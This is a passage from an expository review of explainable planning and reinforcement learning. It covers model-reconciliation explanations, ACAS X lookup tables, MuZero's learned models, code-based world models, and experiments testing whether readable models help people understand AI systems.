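These answers all use the system's own model, so they may not convince someone whose model is different. Suppose a user sees the delivery robot recharge at 40% when its customer is 4 km away. The user assumes that the robot uses 5% per kilometre, so they are puzzled because they think it could have arrived with 20% left. Telling them that the robot has to keep 10% in reserve doesn't help, because 20% is more than enough by their estimate. But once they learn that the robot uses 8% per kilometre, they can work out that only 8% would remain, which is below the 10% reserve.

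Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turn this into a search problem. They give a program both the system's model and the user's, and the program looks for the smallest set of corrections E to the user's model M such that

C(π, M + E) = C*(M + E),

where C is the cost of the system's plan π in the corrected model and C* is the cost of the best plan in that model. In other words, the user should no longer be able to think of a better plan. Every correction has to agree with the system's model.

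Their example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block to another place, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A user who knows none of this thinks the tucking is unnecessary. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to correct this.

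Such explanations can be much shorter than a full list of differences. In two sets of test problems where the models differed in ten ways, one to three corrections were enough. In a third set, on logistics, the models differed in five ways and the user needed four or five corrections.

A minimal explanation may stop working when the user learns more. If the user of the Fetch robot later hears that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because it has no separate step for lowering the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also search for explanations that still work after any further true correction. In this example, the explanation would be that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. These explanations are often longer and usually take more time to find.

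The method generously assumes that the program knows the user's model, which nobody can observe directly, and that the user is as good at planning as the program. The search also slows as the number of differences between the models grows. In one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. The result may be only one of several equally short explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users don't value them equally.

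A correction that makes a plan look right isn't necessarily true. Telling the customer that the robot has to keep 25% in reserve would also make the plan look right, since 20% is less than 25%. The method rules out this lie because it only allows corrections that match the system's model, where the figure is 10%. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without that restriction could deceive people. The restriction doesn't help if the system's model is wrong. If the robot really uses 5% per kilometre, the method replaces the user's correct belief with a false one.

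### ACAS X: a readable model and an unreadable table

A planner can also work out the best action for every possible state in advance. Engineers used this method to design ACAS X, which tells pilots when a collision is possible and how to avoid it.

Its predecessor, TCAS, uses rules. It projects both aircraft forward in a straight line, assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and chooses to climb or descend, whichever gives more separation. It then picks the mildest instruction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. These steps are easy to follow, but engineers added many more rules and thresholds to deal with noisy sensors and unusual encounters. People could read each rule but could not tell what the rules would do together. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that any change to the rules or thresholds could affect the collision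 risk and the number of alerts in ways that were difficult to predict.

For ACAS X, engineers wrote a model instead. In the version that tells pilots to climb or descend, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the climb rates of the two aircraft, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous instruction. The model assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random and that pilots take varying times to respond. It assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small penalty to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction.

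A program then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an instruction costs 1. One second before that moment, an instruction to climb leaves a 2% risk of collision, and giving no instruction leaves a 10% risk. The expected cost is 1 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 21 with the instruction and 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 without it, so the instruction is better. The program records 21 as the cost of this state and uses it to calculate the costs one second earlier, and so on for every state.

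According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the model may need as many as 10 million states. Calculating the costs of the possible instructions takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. The calculation takes into account more possible courses of events than there are particles in the universe, without listing them. In flight, the system looks up the costs in the table and picks the instruction with the lowest cost. The table would show a cost of 21 for climbing and 100 for waiting, but not which events make the cost of waiting so high.

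Engineers have to go back to the model to find that out. Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted the best action for a simplified version and found several surprises. One was that the system issued no instruction in the last five seconds before a collision. In the simplified model, pilots always needed exactly five seconds to respond, so an instruction would have come too late. When the model included faster responses, the system issued instructions closer to the collision.

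The system also surprised people who had worked on TCAS for many years by sometimes waiting to issue an instruction when the two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude. The model treats their future movements as uncertain, so it can be better to wait and see which aircraft ends up higher than to risk sending the pilot the wrong way.

A weakness of ACAS X can also be traced to its model. In simulations, ACAS X cut the collision risk by almost half compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. But when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, it issued over a third more alerts than TCAS, because the engineers had not included such approaches in the model.

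These are good explanations, but people had to notice the pattern, suspect an assumption and, in the first case, change it to see what happened. Each plot also showed only altitude and time, with the climb rates and the previous instruction fixed, so nobody can look at the whole policy this way.

The costs are also less informative than they seem. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning, in which engineers repeatedly tested the system and adjusted it by hand or with an optimisation program. The engineers may therefore have chosen the cost of an alert more to make the finished system behave acceptably than to represent how bad an alert is, much as training sets the weights in a neural network.

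### Exact questions about a huge table

A computer can answer questions about the whole table, even though a person can't read it. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, studied the version for unmanned aircraft, which has five tables of nearly 90 million states each. They converted the tables into decision diagrams that give the same instruction in every state. A program can combine such a diagram with a safety property to check whether any state violates that property.

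For example, Boniol and colleagues proved that the system never orders a turn if a slower aircraft is directly behind, within a certain range of distances and on nearly the same course. But of ten properties that other researchers had proposed for the system, four failed in at least one table, and the program produced an encounter that showed each failure. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties are correct. The researchers who proposed the properties had expected behaviour that minimising the expected cost does not guarantee.

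The conversion also showed that, across the policy as a whole, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation has little influence on the instruction. But the diagrams come to about 1.5 million lines of code, so they are no more readable than the tables. They also leave out the costs, so an engineer can no longer see how close the second-best instruction was.

Earlier researchers had compressed the tables with neural networks, which take up even less space. Boniol and colleagues tested five of these networks and found that they agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the states that need no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that do. Anyone who studied these networks to explain the tables would therefore be misled most often about the states that need a manoeuvre, which are the most important ones.

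### Following a search

Other planners search for a plan when they need one, and keep a record of the options they considered. This record is a faithful account of how the planner reached its decision, but it is usually far too long for a person to read. If every chess position has 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead covers 810,000 lines of play. A program can skip many of them, because one good reply is enough to show that a move is bad. But even if it skips as many as possible, it has to examine 1,799 lines to be sure of the result, and real programs look much further than four moves ahead.

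Fox and colleagues say that people generally don't need a description of the algorithm's steps. Many planners choose actions using a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and a user learns nothing new from an answer such as "because it got me closer to the goal."

A question about one alternative can have a much shorter answer. The answer to "Why not take the pawn?" may be just the opponent's reply that would win the queen. If the chosen move and the alternative are both reasonable, the program can only compare its estimates of the positions at the end of each line. In AlphaZero, a neural network produces these estimates, so the explanation depends on numbers that nobody has explained.

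Explaining why a planner found no plan can be even harder. Sometimes the reason is simple. If the customer is 12 km away, the trip requires 8 × 12 + 10 = 106% charge, so even a full battery isn't enough. But with twenty customers and a delivery time for each, the only proof may be that the program tried every combination. Fox and colleagues say that turning such a search into a short, clear argument is extremely challenging.

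### What MuZero's model can answer

MuZero also plans with a model, but it learns that model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the model "value-equivalent" because it only has to predict what matters for planning, such as rewards. The delivery robot earns nothing whether a road is closed or an order is cancelled. A robot with such a model could predict this correctly even if its hidden state didn't distinguish a closed road from a cancelled order.

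A user could still ask such a system "why not B?" and get a predicted reward for B. He, Moerland and colleagues tested how accurate these predictions are in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. For states that the agents reached, the researchers took every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) and compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the agent would have received.

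Prediction errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's usual behaviour. This is a serious problem for answering "why not B?", because the answer depends on predictions about an action the agent did not choose, and those tend to be the least reliable.

MuZero's plans also depend on a separate network that guides its search toward promising moves. He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced MuZero's estimates of future reward with simulations in the learned model. The search then failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout, and did only moderately well with the pole. The guidance seems to keep the search close to familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. MuZero's choices do not follow from its model in the way that ACAS X's table follows from its model and costs.

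The pictures that Guei and colleagues decoded from MuZero's hidden states have a similar weakness. They were less accurate for positions from early in training, which no longer came up once the network was trained. In Go, for example, the decoded boards showed blurred stones where there were none. In Atari games, the predictions got much worse beyond five steps, perhaps because the network was never trained to predict further ahead.

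Better vision alone would not solve the problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that a system can have all the relevant information and still have trouble learning how its environment changes if that information is in a complicated form. *world2vec* (2026) presents a learned model meant to be interpretable, in which one network turns observations into numbers and an equation describes how these numbers change after each action. Researchers can read the environment's dynamics from the equation if it has a suitable form and the method's statistical assumptions hold.

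### World models written as code

A language model can also write a world model as an ordinary program, which people can inspect and which gives the same prediction every time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts this with asking the language model itself to predict what happens next. The survey describes a 2025 system by Lehrach and colleagues that turns a game's written rules into Python code, which a search program then uses to choose moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another system, WorldCoder, in which a language model writes and corrects the code but is not used when the code runs.

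A program can be checked against recordings of what really happened. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes GIF-MCTS, which uses search to select the version of the code that best accounts for the recorded events. *Mind-Studio* (2026) runs the code on recordings it has set aside and sends up to 20 wrong predictions back to the language model for a local repair. It does this at most three times.

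*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) shows how much an accurate program can help. It compared several ways of choosing actions in a small simulated world:

| How the agent chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Looking ahead in the real environment | 7.5 |
| Looking ahead in the checked program | 7.5 |
| A simple rule, without a model | 5.0 |
| At random | 3.8 |
| Looking ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 |

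The last result is partly due to replies the software could not interpret, and the language model looked two steps ahead instead of three. But the program's predictions matched the environment exactly, so its answer to "why not B?" would be correct as well as readable.

In a more complicated environment, the code may be easy to read but wrong. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes a task in which an agent pushes a block. One program treated the block as a circle and rotated it about the wrong point. Anyone who knows the block's shape can find this mistake in the program, whereas in a network like MuZero's it would have been spread over thousands of weights. The paper's method later raised the score on this task from 12.8% to 92.3% without human-written physics code.

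Reading the code can also reveal errors that don't show up in the recordings. Suppose the delivery robot has always taken four minutes per kilometre. A program that subtracts 8% of the battery's charge per kilometre and one that subtracts 2% per minute fit every recorded trip equally well, but their predictions differ if the robot has to wait at a level crossing. An engineer who sees "minutes" in the code can ask whether the robot uses power while it stands still, and test this before the robot has to wait on a delivery.

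### What an investigator could find out

Suppose a delivery robot sets off with 60% charge to a customer 4 km away and runs out of power on the way. If it used an explicit model, an investigator can read its assumption that each kilometre uses 8% of the battery, its goal of delivering the parcel with at least 10% left, and the options it compared, which were to arrive with 28% now or to recharge first and arrive later with more. If the log shows 45% left after the first kilometre, when the model predicted 52%, the investigator knows that either the assumption about consumption or the battery reading was wrong.

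The investigator can't tell from the model which of these it was, or why the designers chose 8%. If the robot had planned a whole day of deliveries, the investigator might also be unable to explain why the planner preferred this order of customers to thousands of others, but could still find out why it preferred this order to any particular one of them. With a model like MuZero's, the investigator could read the reward that people had chosen, but would have to find out by experiment what the robot had predicted would happen on the road.

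## Do people understand readable systems better?

An investigator who can read the delivery robot's model may still miss its errors. Finding them depends as much on the reader as on the model, so a claim that a system is interpretable needs to be tested in experiments with people.

Such experiments can measure satisfaction, prediction, error detection and the quality of joint decisions. Suppose a dispatcher supervises the robot and can see its rule, that battery − 8 × distance must be at least 10. The dispatcher may find the rule satisfying and correctly predict that the robot will recharge at 40% with 4 km to go. On an icy day, when each kilometre uses more than 8%, they may notice that the robot is about to start a trip it can't finish. The dispatcher and the robot together may also deliver more parcels than either would alone. These outcomes don't always occur together, since someone who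 knows the rule by heart can predict every decision, including the bad ones, without noticing that they are bad.

### Pricing apartments with a visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features. Some people saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its price estimate. The researchers adjusted the two versions to give the same price for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from what people saw rather than from how good the model was.

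The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would say, saw its actual price, and then gave their own estimate. A fifth group had no model. These are the average results for ten ordinary apartments:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between own estimate and model's price | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
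| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the simple model's weights were the best at predicting its output, as the researchers expected. But people who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind those who saw no weights.

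People who could read the simple model were better at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely than people given the hidden eight-feature model. On these apartments, people would have made smaller errors by copying the model's price. Their estimates were much more accurate with a model than without one, but being able to read the model made almost no difference to accuracy.

The last two apartments had too many bathrooms for their size. One had three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each. People who could see the weights could have worked this out, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see them. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms, so the researchers could compare estimates with its actual selling price. People who saw the weights made larger errors than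 people who didn't, and those without any model did best. A second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

The third experiment did not. Its 1,000 participants first priced every apartment on their own, and only then saw the model and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's price:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

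Someone who raises their estimate from $1 million to $1.2 million after seeing the model's prediction of $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The readable model again influenced people's price estimates for ordinary apartments no more than the other models did. But this time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

There were two likely reasons. These participants had already looked closely at each apartment before they saw the model. They also hadn't guessed the model's price, whereas in the first two experiments that guess stayed on the screen and may have influenced people's own estimates. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, therefore left out the guessing and showed half of the participants a message that pointed out unusual apartments. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the average estimates were:

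| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Seeing the weights was a disadvantage even without the guessing, but only when there was no message. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd combination of features. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not record what people paid attention to.

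The researchers did benefit from the visible weights. They saw that the model gave too much weight to extra bathrooms, and used this to design apartments that it would overprice. A readable model can therefore help people look for faults in it, even if it doesn't help its ordinary users.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

The best-known experiments on agents concern explanations of neural networks, not readable policies. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested 124 people at Oregon State University who had no training in AI. The participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank that had to attack one of four areas of the map. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

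One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The reward bars split each action's expected return by type of reward, like the earlier table of the delivery robot's expected gains and losses. The saliency maps showed how much these estimates changed when the researchers altered an object, for instance by changing its health or turning a friend into an enemy.

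At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. Reward bars clearly helped, while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain. Only eight people noticed a fault in the agent, and all of them had seen the reward bars. The agent predicted that it would lose points for hitting its friends even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked at random during training.

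Participants also predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it. Their accuracy varied by decision, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At three of them, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. At one of these three, someone without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while someone with both tried to account for several more factors and got it wrong.

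Reward bars were more useful when the agent did something unexpected. It ignored enemy tanks whenever there was another enemy to attack, even if the tanks were threatening a friendly city. In one such case, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, and most of those who were right had seen the bars. But for two other decisions, no group did better than random guessing.

People who saw reward bars also reported a higher mental load than those who saw only saliency maps. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) counted 17 cases in which someone with both explanations ran out of time, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

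The group that described the agent best was sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. Measuring only one of these outcomes would have given a misleading picture of the explanations.

Other evidence on saliency maps is also mixed. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), maps that highlighted important objects were no better than plain screenshots at helping people predict a Pac-Man agent's behaviour. But Anderson and colleagues mention that Greydanus's maps seemed to help non-experts recognise the Atari agents with planted hints.

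### Explanations from a causal model of the game

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues produced explanations from a causal model, which describes what affects what in the agent's environment. They used a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables.

First, people draw a diagram of the causes. For example, building supply depots increases the number of depots, more depots allow more troops, and more troops destroy more enemy units and buildings. Each arrow that depends on an action is labeled with that action's name. While the agent learns to play, a program uses the agent's recorded experience to fit an equation for each effect, such as the number of depots after the agent builds one.

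To answer "Why did the agent build a depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward and reports only the immediate effect and the variables just before the reward. To answer "Why not barracks?", it also traces the effects of building barracks and compares the two cases. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot, and barracks would be the better choice only if it had three. The program therefore answers that the agent needs more depots and that its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

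The neural network that chooses the actions plays no part in producing this explanation, so the explanation may not be faithful to the network. To check this, Madumal and colleagues used the equations to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% for a simulated two-legged walker.

The experiment on people had 120 participants in four equal groups. They watched clips of the agent playing, and three of the groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips, with two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know":

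| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.9 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.2 |
| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so people without an explanation had learned very little about the agent. The simpler causal explanations helped significantly, but people who received them still scored far below perfect. Adding detail did not help further.

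People also rated the causal explanations as more satisfying and more complete than the ones that named a variable. Their predictions had improved, but they did not report understanding the agent significantly better, and their trust in it did not rise significantly either. The lack of a rise in trust is not necessarily a failure, because people who understand a poor player better should trust it less. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

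### Few direct comparisons

Finding out whether readable policies are better for people requires comparing them with post-hoc explanations on the same task, but few researchers have done this yet. Recent studies mostly compare post-hoc methods with one another or test a readable policy on its own.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) is an example of the first kind. Participants had to work out which of several goals an agent was pursuing, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. With the best method, which was designed to explain what the agent would achieve in the future, they were right 53.0% of the time. With a saliency method, they were right only 22.5% of the time and consistently mistook one goal for another. The saliency maps showed which features mattered to the network, but people associated those features with a different goal.

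In Qian, Guo and Zhao's *ReShap* (2026), 50 people worked out what a decision tree would do in the game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree was a copy of a neural network's policy, and its inputs were 16 numbers that another network calculated from the screen. In one situation, a reader checks that number 13 is above 0.81, number 7 is at most 1.97 and number 11 is at most 20.08, and concludes the tree will choose action 7.

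Anyone can follow these steps without knowing whether a ghost is nearby. A correct answer therefore shows that the tree is simulatable, but not that the reader understands why the move is good. The study also had no group that saw a different explanation, so it can't show whether the tree was better than a saliency map or no explanation. Qian and colleagues say that future work should give the inputs a meaning.

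In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), 131 people used a tool to look for good plans and could ask it for explanations. They earned a bonus of up to £5 depending on how good their plan was, which gave them a reason to use the explanations well. This is a good way to study joint decisions. But both groups received planning explanations, and a language model was involved for only one of them, so the comparison doesn't show whether an explicit planner is easier to work with than a neural network.

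### Measuring without people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to use automatic measures instead. Kohler and colleagues estimate simulatability from running time and program size. These measures are consistent with some earlier user studies, which found that decision trees are easier to understand than equations and that a tree's size affects how easy it is to understand. This gives the measures some support, but only for broad comparisons.

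In the apartment experiments, people who could see the weights predicted the output of a two-weight model better than that of an eight-weight model. But a model's size couldn't have been used to predict when people would miss its mistakes, because size stays the same whether the weights are visible or hidden, and whether or not a message points out an unusual apartment.

A language model could also do the rating. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared automatic scores with the judgements of three expert developers, who rated descriptions of how agents behaved in the board game Diplomacy. For one method of producing descriptions, the scores predicted the experts' judgements of interpretability with 90% accuracy and of helpfulness with 95%. For another, the figures were 85% and 75%. These results are promising, but only three people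 gave ratings, and a description they considered helpful might not have helped them find more faults.

Automatic measures can't replace experiments with people, but they can still save effort by showing which explanations are worth testing. There is no point in testing a causal model on people if it predicts an agent's actions little better than chance.

### Experts and harder tasks

Most of these participants were lay people who spent at most a couple of hours on a small problem. A doctor who uses the same readable model every day might learn where it fails or might stop checking it, but an experiment with a dozen apartments wouldn't show either effect.

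Technical training doesn't guarantee that people will use interpretability tools better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists placed too much trust in two such tools, SHAP and one that produces readable models, and misused them. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, however, seem to have learned from them.

The apartment experiments also did not test the choice engineers often face between accuracy and readability, because the hidden model was as accurate as the visible one. In practice, a neural network may be more accurate than any readable model engineers can find. People might then make better decisions with the network even if they understood it less.

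A more demanding experiment could give one group of engineers a robot with a readable policy and another group a robot controlled by a neural network, with the best available explanations. The researchers would plant the same faults in both robots, such as a preference for routes that were safe only in the simulator. They would then count the faults each group found and measure how well the robots worked afterwards. The engineers would need days or weeks instead of a single session, because faults in a real robot may appear only in rare situations.
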